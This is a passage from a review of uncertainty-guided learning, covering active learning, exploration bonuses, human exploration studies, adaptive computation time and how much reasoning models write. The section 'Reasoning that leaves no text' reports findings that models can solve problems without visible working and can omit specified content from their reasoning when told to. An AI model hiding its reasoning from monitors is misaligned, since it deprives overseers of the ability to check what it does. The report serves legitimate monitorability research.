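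Werner and colleagues show that with only three runs, which is common in this field, the same method can look significantly better or significantly worse than random selection on the same dataset. They also built an artificial dataset with a patch of noisy examples where the model is likely to be most uncertain. Margin, entropy and least confidence did badly on it, as expected. BALD should in theory ignore noise, but it also did badly, possibly because a neural network can only approximate the BALD score.

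Random selection also tends to do well at the start, when a model has too little training data to identify the examples it needs. In *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025), a study of models that estimate blood flow, random selection was best with 4 to 32 training examples and active selection was best with 64 or 128. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) adds that active learning can lose its advantage when it requests many labels at once or when the data change after training.

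People seem to make a similar adjustment. According to *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, they usually explored the option they knew less about, but preferred the better-known one when they were very uncertain about both. This did not impair their learning.

### Choosing training data for language models

Recent results for language models are also mixed. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied training in which a judge compares two of a model's responses and the model learns to produce responses more like the preferred one. Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. It did help stabilise one small model, Gemma-2B. In one comparison, random selection lowered its score on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with large differences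 between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

The study by Oh and colleagues is not a clean test of uncertainty sampling. Their method first picked prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, but then picked the response pairs between which the model already had the strongest preference. They also tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters.

In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a model learned to check the steps of a solution better from 256,000 actively selected examples than from the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million.

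Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, select maths questions for reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that do better than average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. They therefore prefer questions with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. This value is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. They prove, under some assumptions, that this value limits how much a single training step can improve the model, although a high limit does not guarantee a large improvement.

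The method usually tries out four times as many questions as it needs, with eight attempts at each, and trains on the quarter with the highest scores. Final accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points across five combinations of training algorithm and dataset, using models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In one case, the model matched the ordinary method's best accuracy in 40% as many steps. But each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so training was only about twice as fast.

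*Goldilocks RL* (2026) avoids much of this trial and error by training a separate predictor to estimate how much the model's results will vary on a question it has not yet attempted. The estimate is a little like a student's judgment of how easy an item will be to learn.

### Following progress

Other methods choose goals by how fast the learner is improving. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language-model agent in a text game where it could pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. The agent had 25,000 goals, 80% of which were impossible. A second copy of the language model learned to predict the agent's chance of achieving each goal, C(g). Learning progress was the absolute change in this estimate over recent training, |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|, and a selection routine favoured goals with high learning progress. The agent reached at least 90% success on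 all four kinds of possible goal, which it did not do when it practised goals at random or when the researchers tracked progress on each goal separately. A version that relied on experts to group similar goals learned even faster.

Suppose a learner has four tasks and can practise only one.

| Task | Success rate before | Success rate now | Shortfall from 100% | p(1 − p) | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
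| Already mastered | 95% | 95% | 5 points | 0.05 | 0 |
| Improving | 40% | 60% | 40 points | 0.24 | 20 points |
| Predicting a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50 points | 0.25 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 100 points | 0 | 0 |

A learner who always practises the task with the largest shortfall will choose the impossible task. A learner who chooses the task with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, will avoid the impossible task but choose the coin toss, where p is 0.5 and practice doesn't help. Only a learner who follows learning progress will choose the task on which practice is improving performance.

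Uncertainty sampling resembles discrepancy reduction, because both favour the material the learner knows least well and can waste effort on material it cannot learn. Learning-progress methods resemble the region of proximal learning, in which a student keeps studying while her judgment of learning is rising fast enough. Selecting by p(1 − p) falls between the two, because it avoids very easy and very hard material but does not depend on whether the learner is improving. Unlike the human model, MAGELLAN treats a falling success rate like a rising one, so the agent returns to goals it has begun to forget.

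There is some evidence that learning progress influences what people choose to learn. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore environments containing sequences they could learn to predict. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making faster progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among learning activities and reached a similar conclusion. These results fit Metcalfe and Kornell's stopping rule. But Poli and colleagues inferred progress with a computational model, so their result does not show directly that people judge how fast they are learning.

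### Known and unknown answers

A student restudying the Spanish word *buhardilla* can see that it means "skylight", but she needs to remember it and may have to come back to it several times. In active learning, the reviewer's label gives the model information it could not have looked up, and the program can reuse that label without requesting it again. The credit card company is mainly short of labels, while time is the student's main constraint. A judgment of learning predicts whether she will recall the word later, whereas an uncertainty score describes what the model would answer now.

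Some cases of study choice are closer to active learning. Metcalfe and Kornell showed 24 students general-knowledge questions without the answers and asked them to choose half to study with the answers. Of these students, 22 chose questions that were harder on average than the ones they declined. Like the students who designed antennas, they were asking for information they did not have. Conversely, the maths questions that Foster and colleagues used had known answers. Their method saves computing time instead of labels, which makes it more like a student deciding which exercises to practise.

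A more important difference is that students choose what to study themselves, whereas in active learning the selection rule usually sits outside the model being trained. Foster and colleagues add their rule to the training software in fewer than 20 lines of code. Even in MAGELLAN, the agent that pursues the goals does not choose them. The closest human parallel may be the group in Atkinson's experiment who studied German words that a computer picked using a model of what they had learned. They learned well, but they did not regulate their own study. Whether the model and its selection rule together count as a system that controls itself depends on what one includes in the system and whose rule it is.

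### Monitoring that changes learning

Active learning uses a network's scores to change how it is trained, whereas a threshold only filters its answers and leaves its processing unchanged. If an engineer starts with two identical networks and uses the scores to choose training examples for only one of them, their parameters will soon differ. The choice of score matters too, since replacing margin with entropy would send photo B to the reviewer instead of photo A. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the score changes learning, which is an object-level process. This is true even when active learning does no better than random selection, just as a student is still regulating her study when her extra effort doesn't help her learn.

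It is less clear that the score is a self-evaluation. Entropy, like SelectiveNet's selection output, may only reflect blur in a photo. BALD's score is a better candidate, because it is designed to separate what the model has yet to learn from noise in the data. But one could object that the model's parameters describe how labels depend on inputs, so uncertainty about the parameters is uncertainty about the world.

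Gaven and colleagues call their agent's estimates of its own success metacognitive monitoring. Some of the estimates' accuracy must come from recognising goals that no agent could achieve, but not all of it can. The possible goals stayed the same while the agent got better at them, so the estimates had to change to stay accurate. As with SelectiveNet, a comparison with another system would help. If the estimates predicted equally well the success of an agent that had practised different goals, they would mostly be estimates of how hard the goals are.

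## Exploration guided by uncertainty in reinforcement learning

An active learner uses up labels or training time to get information. An agent that learns from reward often has to give up some reward instead, because it must pass up an option it knows to be good to find out about another. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of choosing between a favourite restaurant and one that has just opened. Going to the favourite is exploitation, and trying the new one is exploration. Researchers often study this choice with bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees only what that machine pays.

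### Two ways to use uncertainty

Under the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, the agent keeps an estimate Q of each option's average payoff and a measure σ of how uncertain that estimate is. It picks the option with the highest Q + bσ, where b sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty.

Suppose two options have estimated values of 0.6 and 0.5, with uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.3. If b, the weight on uncertainty, is 1, their scores are 0.7 and 0.8, so the agent tries the second. If that option keeps giving rewards of about 0.5 and its uncertainty falls to 0.15, its score drops to 0.65 and the agent switches to the first. An agent that ignored uncertainty would have stayed with the first option and might never have learned whether the second was better.

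Thompson sampling, which has no bonus, draws one value at random from the agent's beliefs about each option and picks the option with the highest draw. Draws for an uncertain option vary widely, so the agent sometimes picks it even if its estimated value is lower. For two options with bell-shaped beliefs, *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* gives the probability of picking the first as Φ((Q₁ − Q₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies both rules to options with estimated values of 0.6 and 0.5.

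| Uncertainty of first and second option | UCB scores | UCB picks | Thompson sampling picks the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.8 | Second | 38% of the time |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.6 | First | 38% |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.6 | First | 24% |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.8 | First | 41% |

UCB responds to relative uncertainty, which is how much more uncertain one option is than the other. Thompson sampling, at least with two options, responds to their total uncertainty. Swapping the two options' uncertainties therefore changes UCB's choice but makes no difference to Thompson sampling. Psychologists call UCB's pattern directed exploration and Thompson sampling's pattern random exploration.

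### Directed and random exploration in people

Samuel Gershman designed a bandit task to separate the two patterns, and he and Tomov's team used it with 31 people in a brain scanner. Each machine was labelled as safe, meaning it always paid the same amount, or risky, meaning its payouts varied around a fixed average. Directed exploration should make people favour a risky machine over a safe one with the same average. Random exploration should make them choose less consistently between two risky machines than between two safe ones.

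Tomov and colleagues modelled each choice with the equation

P(choose 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU),

where V is the difference in estimated value, RU is the relative uncertainty σ₁ − σ₂, and TU is the total uncertainty √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If w₃ is zero, the equation describes UCB, and if w₂ is zero, it describes Thompson sampling. The fitted weights were 0.166, 0.175 and 0.005, all significantly above zero. Leaving aside the third term, an extra point of uncertainty therefore attracted people about as much as an extra point of expected payoff. The direct comparison of two risky machines with two safe ones gave weaker evidence for random exploration (p = 0.07).

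Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, again found both directed and random exploration in two studies with a total of 985 people. The two kinds may also depend on different brain processes. Tomov and colleagues cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex affected directed but not random exploration.

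None of this shows that people consulted their own confidence. In the scanner study, a statistical model calculated the uncertainties from the payoffs, and the labels told people which machines varied. Someone who enjoys gambling would also favour the risky machine. That preference should last a whole block of trials, whereas an uncertainty bonus should shrink as the person learns the machine's average. But in the model the risky machine is always the more uncertain one, so a constant taste for risk could account for part of w₂.

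### Asking people how sure they are

In *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning*, Boldt, Blundell and De Martino (2019) measured confidence directly. Thirty people chose between two slot machines. On a quarter of the trials, they instead rated each machine's average payoff and how confident they were in that rating. The researchers counted a choice as exploration if the person picked the machine they had last rated lower, which happened 22% of the time.

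People explored more when they were less confident about the machine they rated higher (a standardised coefficient of −0.59), even when the analysis accounted for the difference between the two ratings. Their confidence about the lower-rated machine had no significant separate effect. UCB predicts instead that doubt about the higher-rated machine would raise its score and keep people on it, while doubt about the other machine would draw them to it. Thompson sampling fits the results better, though it predicts that doubt about either machine should affect exploration equally.

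An unsure person's opinion may change quickly, so some of the apparent explorers may simply have revised their ratings and picked the machine they now thought was better.

It is also unclear what the confidence ratings measured. They were lower for machines with more variable payoffs (−0.37), but in this experiment they did not change significantly over the course of a block. In an earlier experiment, where people mostly watched payoffs and rated them, average confidence rose from 0.36 in the first half of a block to 0.58 in the second. Boldt and colleagues think the ratings reflect both a machine's inherent risk and how little the person knows about the machine.

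Kobe Desender, Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung separated confidence from accuracy in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (2018), much as Metcalfe and Finn had with word pairs. They had people make perceptual decisions based on either weak or variable evidence, and matched the two conditions for accuracy. People were less confident when the evidence was variable, and they more often asked for further information before answering. The first experiment had 20 participants, and a preregistered replication with 50 gave the same result.

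Accuracy cannot explain the difference, but the display might, since people could ask for another look just because the evidence seemed mixed. A follow-up, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, partly answers this. Confidence still predicted requests to see the stimulus again when the analysis accounted for accuracy, response time, and the average and variability of the colours shown. The effect of variability was no longer significant, though it came close (p = 0.069).

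The purpose of exploration is clearer when exploring earns no reward. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 people explored tables that each held two decks of cards, to learn which deck had more cards of a particular colour. They earned nothing until a later test. Their choices depended more on how uncertain the answer was, as estimated by a statistical model, than on how few cards they had seen. They tended to return to tables they had already sampled more, because those were harder to learn. A simple preference for unfamiliar tables would have produced the opposite pattern.

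### Approximating uncertainty in large environments

An agent with two slot machines can easily keep a separate σ for each. An agent that plays a video game from the pixels may never see exactly the same screen twice, so it has to approximate σ. Engineers usually turn that approximation into an extra reward. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) write the total reward as r = rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ comes from the environment, rⁱ is the exploration bonus and β is its weight. The agent learns to seek this total reward, so a bonus can draw it towards a distant room as well as affect its next move.

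The simplest bonus depends on visit counts. A bonus of 1/√n after n visits is 0.5 after four visits and 0.1 after a hundred. In large environments, the agent has to group similar states or estimate the counts.

A second approach trains several networks and treats the disagreement among their predictions as uncertainty. The networks should agree about states for which they have plenty of training data and disagree about others. But they can also agree about states that are absent from their training data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore adds the output of a different fixed random network to each network's predictions, so that the predictions differ until training makes them converge. This addition was critical in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

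A third approach uses prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe next and earns a bonus for being wrong. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses a variant in which one network learns to predict the output of a second network whose random weights never change. The error is small for familiar screens and large for new ones. With this bonus, the agent beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations and occasionally completed the first level. The bonus is harder to interpret than a count. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that it has no fixed scale, and that the rate at which it shrinks with repeated visits depends on how the network learns.

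### The noisy television

An agent that receives a bonus for prediction errors can get stuck watching a television that shows random static, because it can never predict the next image and so keeps receiving the bonus. Researchers call this the "noisy-TV problem". Like entropy in active learning, the bonus does not distinguish uncertainty the agent could reduce by learning (epistemic uncertainty) from uncertainty due to noise (aleatoric uncertainty).

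In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent rewarded for raw prediction error kept returning to random squares, and its model of the environment stopped improving. Such distraction can do less harm when the agent also has a goal. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent using Burda's bonus spent about two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent that explored by pursuing a goal, but adding the television reduced both agents' success rates by similar amounts, about 11% and 8%.

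Hou and colleagues instead reward the agent for learning progress, the signal that guided MAGELLAN's choice of goals. One network predicts what the agent will observe. A second network learns to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The bonus is this predicted earlier error minus the first network's current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Static earns a bonus of about zero because, as with a coin toss, training does not improve the predictions.

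Errors on random images vary by chance, so comparing one error before an update with one error after it could make the agent seem to be learning from those images. The second network removes some of this chance variation by estimating the average earlier error. In Hou and colleagues' tests, the agent explored more of a maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents with other bonuses.

The noisy television problem can also affect people. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people searched a network of 61 images for goals worth two, three or four Swiss francs. One part of the network held 50 images in which most actions led to another image at random. By design, each person was very likely to find only one of the three goals. Those who found the two-franc goal kept searching for just as long in later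 rounds, and spent much of that time in the random part. They had a reason to search because they knew that better goals existed, but some people who had already found the four-franc goal also kept visiting the random part.

Most of them could draw the route to the goal afterwards, so they were not simply lost. An agent seeking information would have explored the random part less over time, whereas a model that seeks novelty reproduced people's behaviour. This result seems to conflict with the card experiment, where exposure predicted people's choices poorly. One difference is that the card players knew exactly which questions they had to answer, so they could judge what they still needed to learn.

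### Exploration by language-model agents

Recent work suggests that language-model agents often explore badly. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose batches of experiments in seven tasks, such as improving a protein or a chemical reaction. The models saw the results after each batch. The researchers used a separate statistical model to measure how uncertain the outcome of each chosen experiment was.

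The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but they chose less uncertain experiments than UCB, Thompson sampling or even a rule that always picked the experiment with the highest predicted value did. Their choices stayed close to experiments already listed in the prompt. The strength of the intention to explore stated in a trace was unrelated to two of three measures of actual exploration and only weakly related to the third. Telling the models to explore changed none of the measures.

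Akke and colleagues conclude that the models intend to explore but cannot tell where the uncertainty lies, which would be a failure of monitoring. Giving them a tool that estimated uncertainty closed about half the gap with the uncertainty-seeking statistical methods. Since the models still explored less than those methods, some of the problem may lie in control. Removing past results from the prompt brought them to about the level of Thompson sampling. But the models could then learn from the data only through the tool, so some of this change may have come from relying on its suggestions. Their performance also did not clearly improve.

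The measure of uncertainty also came from a separate statistical model. A language model with relevant chemical knowledge could be confident about an experiment to which the statistical model assigned high uncertainty. To test whether a language model follows its own uncertainty, researchers would need to ask it to predict the result of each candidate experiment and rate its confidence, then compare its choices with those ratings.

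Prior knowledge can affect exploration even in a simple bandit task. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that models explored less when the options had meaningful names. This helped performance when the names matched the rewards but seriously hurt it when they were misleading.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents vary their actions without being curious. They count an agent as curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions through interaction, chooses actions that should improve them further, and keeps the improvement when the interaction is no longer in its context. The third condition, which they describe as acting to learn instead of learning while acting, is a coupling requirement for curiosity. They insist that the predictions be about the environment,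 not the agent's own outputs. But to choose actions that should improve its predictions, an agent also needs some estimate of where they are poor, and that is an estimate about the agent itself.

### The agent's knowledge or the world's variability

An exploration bonus affects behaviour by changing where the agent goes, and so what data it collects and what it learns. But the agent may have learned only that certain places yield a bonus, much as a reward-trained agent might learn which stimuli to decline. If any part of the system monitors the agent's knowledge, it is the part that calculates the bonus.

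Thompson sampling is a harder case, because it can work without measuring uncertainty. An agent with several value networks can pick one at random and follow it for a while. It will explore more where the networks disagree, although nothing in the agent compares them. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the uncertainty affects behaviour without first passing to a meta-level. Hou and colleagues' agent is a better candidate for metacognition, since its second network models the errors of the first and helps determine what the first learns.

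Even so, a signal might track only how variable the world is, rather than what the agent knows. An experimenter could test this by erasing what the prediction networks have learned about a familiar room and, separately, making the room noisier without changing the networks.

| Signal | After erasing the agent's knowledge | After making the room noisier |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the room | No change | No change |
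| Prediction error | Rises until the agent relearns | Rises and stays high |
| Disagreement between networks | Rises until they relearn | Little lasting change, if they work as intended |
| Learning progress | Rises once relearning begins | Little lasting change, if it works as intended |

Suppose an agent has explored a room, and an experimenter either erases what it learned there or adds unpredictable noise to the room. A signal of the agent's own knowledge should respond to the erasure and have no lasting response to the noise. Visit counts fail the first test because the erasure doesn't change them, and raw prediction error fails the second because it stays high as long as the noise continues. Disagreement between models and learning progress should pass both tests, though neural networks only approximate these measures. The agent should also return to the room after losing its knowledge,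 and stop returning once it has relearned what it can.

Experimenters can vary how many of a slot machine's payoffs a person sees, though they cannot erase what she already knows about it. Her uncertainty about the machine's average payoff should be roughly s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of its payoffs and n is the number she has seen. Her uncertainty would be 5 points both for a machine with a standard deviation of 20 points after 16 payoffs and for one with a standard deviation of 10 after four. If she tracks her own knowledge, she should be equally confident about both averages. If she tracks only variability, she should be less confident about the first machine, and if she only counts observations, less confident about the second. Experimenters could then test whether her confidence guides which machine she tries next by changing it without changing the payoffs she sees, perhaps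 through misleading feedback about her estimates.

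## Adaptive computation and the length of reasoning

Most people think longer about a hard puzzle than an easy one. A standard neural network performs the same number of operations on every input, but engineers have built networks that vary the number. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, also write much more on some problems than on others. This variation doesn't by itself show that a model is monitoring itself and regulating its effort, because a pocket calculator can also take more steps to divide numbers with more digits, without any self-monitoring.

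### Learning when to halt

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) presents a method that lets a network that repeatedly applies the same operation to its internal state learn how many steps to take on each input. After every step, the network produces a provisional output and a halting value between 0 and 1. It stops when the sum of the halting values reaches 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant (0.01 in Graves's experiments). The final output is a weighted average of the provisional outputs. Each step's weight is its halting value, except that the last step gets what Graves calls the remainder, the amount needed to make the weights add up to 1.

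Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The running total is 0.2, then 0.5, then 1.1, so the network stops at step three. The remainder is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the three weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the provisional outputs were 1, 2 and 4, the final output would be 2.8.

Without a reason to stop, the network would run for as long as possible to avoid errors, so training adds a penalty of τ(N + R), where N is the number of steps, R is the remainder and τ is a number the engineer chooses. In the example, the penalty is 3.5τ. Because the number of steps changes in jumps, training adjusts the remainder instead. Raising the first halting value from 0.2 to 0.3 would cut the remainder to 0.4, and enough such changes would bring the total to 0.99 by the second step. On a task with a single input, Graves's equations imply that training raises an earlier step's halting value whenever moving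 weight to that step from the last one would add less than τ to the loss per unit of weight. The network thus learns to trade accuracy against time at a rate the engineer has set. Graves found that the network's behaviour was very sensitive to τ.

In one test, the network received 64 numbers at once and had to work out whether they included an odd number of ones. An ordinary network got almost 40% of the answers wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or less, the adaptive networks' average error was below 5%, and the successful ones took more steps when fewer of the numbers were zero. But the ordinary network took only one step per input, so the improvement may come just from having extra steps, and a network that always took twenty might have done as well.

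Halting values can also be misleading. On a logic task, some networks took more than ten steps on the easiest inputs, which required a single operation. In a variant where the penalty depended on the expected number of steps, networks learned to set the first halting value just below the threshold and the following ones to zero, then stopped much later. This kept the expected number of steps low even though the network still carried out all the computation. A high halting value at the first step therefore did not mean that the network had nearly finished.

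*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) later applied the method to the layers of an image network. *PonderNet* (2021) treats the halting value at each step as the probability of stopping there, given that the network has reached that step. Halting values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 at the first three steps would therefore give a 20% chance of stopping at step one, 24% at step two and about 34% at step three. PonderNet's training averages the losses of the different steps, not their outputs.

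### Confidence thresholds and the value of computation

An early-exit network uses a simpler rule. Engineers attach extra output layers partway through the network, and each one gives a provisional answer. The network stops if its confidence in that answer exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 90%, successive confidences of 60%, 80% and 95% would stop it at the third exit. This threshold controls an object-level process in Nelson and Narens's sense because it cuts the processing short, unlike a filter on a finished classifier.

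Exiting only when confidence reaches a threshold wastes computation on anything unpredictable. Graves trained adaptive networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia's text. They took extra steps at the spaces between words and even more at commas and full stops, but in one passage a network took no extra steps over two random ID numbers, although its predictions there were very uncertain. An early-exit network would have run to its last layer on every digit, because its confidence would never have reached the threshold. Adaptive computation hardly improved accuracy on this task, so the passage doesn't show that allocating steps this way helped.

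The difference matters in a theory that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed around 1990. They treat a computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks. Its value is the expected worth of the best choice after computing, minus the worth of the choice that looks best now, minus a penalty for the time used. If a correct answer earns ten points, a wrong one earns nothing, and another step of thinking loses half a point, the step is worth taking only if it is expected to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.

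| Situation | Chance of being right now | Expected chance after another step | 90% threshold | Value of another step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished | 95% | 97% | Stop | −0.3 points: stop |
| Making progress | 60% | 70% | Continue | +0.5 points: continue |
| Unpredictable | 50% | 50% | Continue | −0.5 points: stop |
| One decisive check left | 92% | 99% | Stop | +0.2 points: continue |

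Whether to keep thinking therefore depends on how much further thought is likely to help, not on low confidence alone. This expected benefit is close to the judged rate of learning that Metcalfe and Kornell's students seemed to follow. But estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Wefald used shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will act after one more step. That assumption fails when one step achieves nothing but two would solve the problem. Graves's network does most of this extra computation during training.

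People may use a different shortcut, which is to settle for less confidence the longer they work on a problem. Rakefet Ackerman calls this the diminishing criterion model and tested it on problem solving in 2014. People's confidence usually rose as they worked on a problem, yet they were least confident in the answers that had taken them longest. The pattern remained even when they could respond "don't know". If their threshold had been fixed, they should have ended at about the same confidence however long they took, so Ackerman concluded that they were lowering it.

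A falling standard can be sensible, because someone who has made no progress in five minutes has some reason to expect little from a sixth. But the standard falls with time spent, regardless of progress, so it could also make her settle for a doubtful answer just as she was starting to see the solution.

### How much reasoning models write

Researchers usually measure a reasoning model's effort in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *OckBench* (2025) reports that, across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, token use generally rose as problems became harder. On problems that the models rarely solved, token use varied widely, and the models often made long attempts that still failed.

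Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found the opposite on very hard puzzles. They used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the puzzle harder without changing its rules. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 wrote more as the puzzles grew, up to about the size at which their accuracy collapsed. Beyond that size they wrote less, though they were well below their token limit. On easy puzzles, the models often found the solution early but kept exploring wrong alternatives.

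The theory of the value of computation would predict the decline on hard puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues call counterintuitive, because further thought is worth little when a problem is either nearly solved or hopeless. Some towers are also impractical to solve in writing, since fifteen disks take at least 32,767 moves. This doesn't show that the models judged the puzzles hopeless, since they may only have learned to write traces of a certain length. The models also date from early 2025, so we can infer little about current ones from the sizes at which they collapsed.

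Spending a similar proportion of extra effort on easy and hard problems is harder to interpret. *Think How to Think* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote longer answers than an ordinary model of the same size, by a similar ratio of about 400% on an easy set of maths problems and a hard one. The paper concludes that reasoning models fail to perceive difficulty. But if ordinary solutions took 200 tokens on the easy set and 600 on the hard one, making both four times as long would add 600 tokens to the easy solutions and 1,800 to the hard ones. The model would still be adding more tokens on harder problems, perhaps because it elaborates every step by about the same amount.

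The best length of reasoning depends on the difficulty of the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts it at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest of five levels of competition maths and 7,500 for the hardest. The paper also examines 312 very long traces that a model produced without being forced to. Accuracy was 52.1% for traces of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. Harder problems lead to both longer traces and more errors, so this decline alone would not show that length does harm. Accuracy fell similarly, from 52.4% to 48.2%, when the researchers imposed the extra length, which is stronger evidence.

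Cutting reasoning short can even improve scores. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models answered questions about what characters in a story believe. They scored better with a token limit than when they stopped on their own, but the best limit ranged from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens depending on the model and the test. Finding the best limit required trying several, so this result does not yet provide a usable rule.

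Training can do better than a fixed limit on reasoning length. AdaptThink, a 2025 method, rewards a model for skipping its written reasoning when it can do so without losing accuracy overall. On three sets of maths problems, it cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 53% and raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Much of the original text was therefore unnecessary. These results do not show whether the trained model estimates its own chance of success, because it could instead be recognising questions that look easy.

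Reasoning traces often contain remarks such as "wait, let me check", which look like monitoring. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers often call any such reflection and revision "metacognition", a usage that matches the psychological concept only loosely. Noticing a problem also need not change a model's behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that when a question lacks information needed to answer it, models often identify the missing premise early, then cycle through self-doubt and guesses about what the user meant.

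### Reasoning that leaves no text

Token counts measure only what a model writes. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which tracks how easily people can oversee AI systems. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

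A short trace may therefore mean that the problem was easy for the model, or that the model did most of the work without writing it down. Trace length understates how much of a problem the model works out, but it may understate the amount of computation by less, because a standard language model performs the same number of operations for each token it writes. A model that answers a 40-minute problem immediately has fitted more of the solution into a fixed amount of processing, without extending that processing.

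### A harness that acts on confidence

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, argue that language models have useful confidence but do not use it to regulate their effort. They asked nine models for a confidence score between 0 and 1 before and after each of 100 problems. Accuracy generally rose with both scores, but the length of reasoning had no consistent relation to either. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote more.

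This is weaker evidence of missing control than it seems. A model gives the second score after it finishes reasoning, so that score could not have determined the length of the reasoning. The length might instead have affected the score, as when students take a long struggle as a sign that they will forget. The first score is a fairer test, but a model that wrote little on a problem it could not solve could still be using its confidence well.

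Cao and colleagues then built software around Claude Sonnet 4.6 to supply the missing control. They call it a metacognitive harness, and it has five stages:

1. The model looks at the problem and rates its feeling of knowing the answer, with a short reason. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. It solves the problem.
3. It rates how certain it is that its answer is correct, again with a reason. The paper calls this a judgment of learning, but in Nelson and Narens's terms it is retrospective confidence.
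4. A small classifier combines the two scores and decides whether to stop or try again, up to four attempts in all. The researchers trained it on 100 separate problems to predict whether the model's answer was right. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, scores and reasons, but not its earlier working, and the prompt tells it to try a different approach.
5. If there are several attempts, another call to a language model picks one of them. It sees the working and the answers but not the confidence scores.

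One question asked in which present-day Vietnamese province the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. The model gave scores of 0.30 before solving it and 0.18 after. The harness used all four attempts, each of which gave a different province, and the final stage picked the right one, Nam Dinh. On an easy programming problem, the scores were 0.30 before and 0.99 after, and the harness stopped after one attempt.

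| Benchmark | Sonnet 4.6 alone | With the harness | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified (expert-level questions) | 48.0% | 60.0% | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 74.3% | 84.3% | 2.6 |
| R-Bench-V (reasoning about images) | 36.1% | 41.1% | 3.2 |
| All 1,859 questions | 48.3% | 56.9% | 2.4 |

The harness raised the average cost of a question from $0.29 to $0.78. Four independent attempts at every question, with a model choosing the final answer, cost $1.42 per question and reached only 53.7% accuracy. The harness helped most when the model's confidence after its first attempt was low, raising accuracy from 16% to 42%, but accuracy fell from 67% to 64% when confidence was high.

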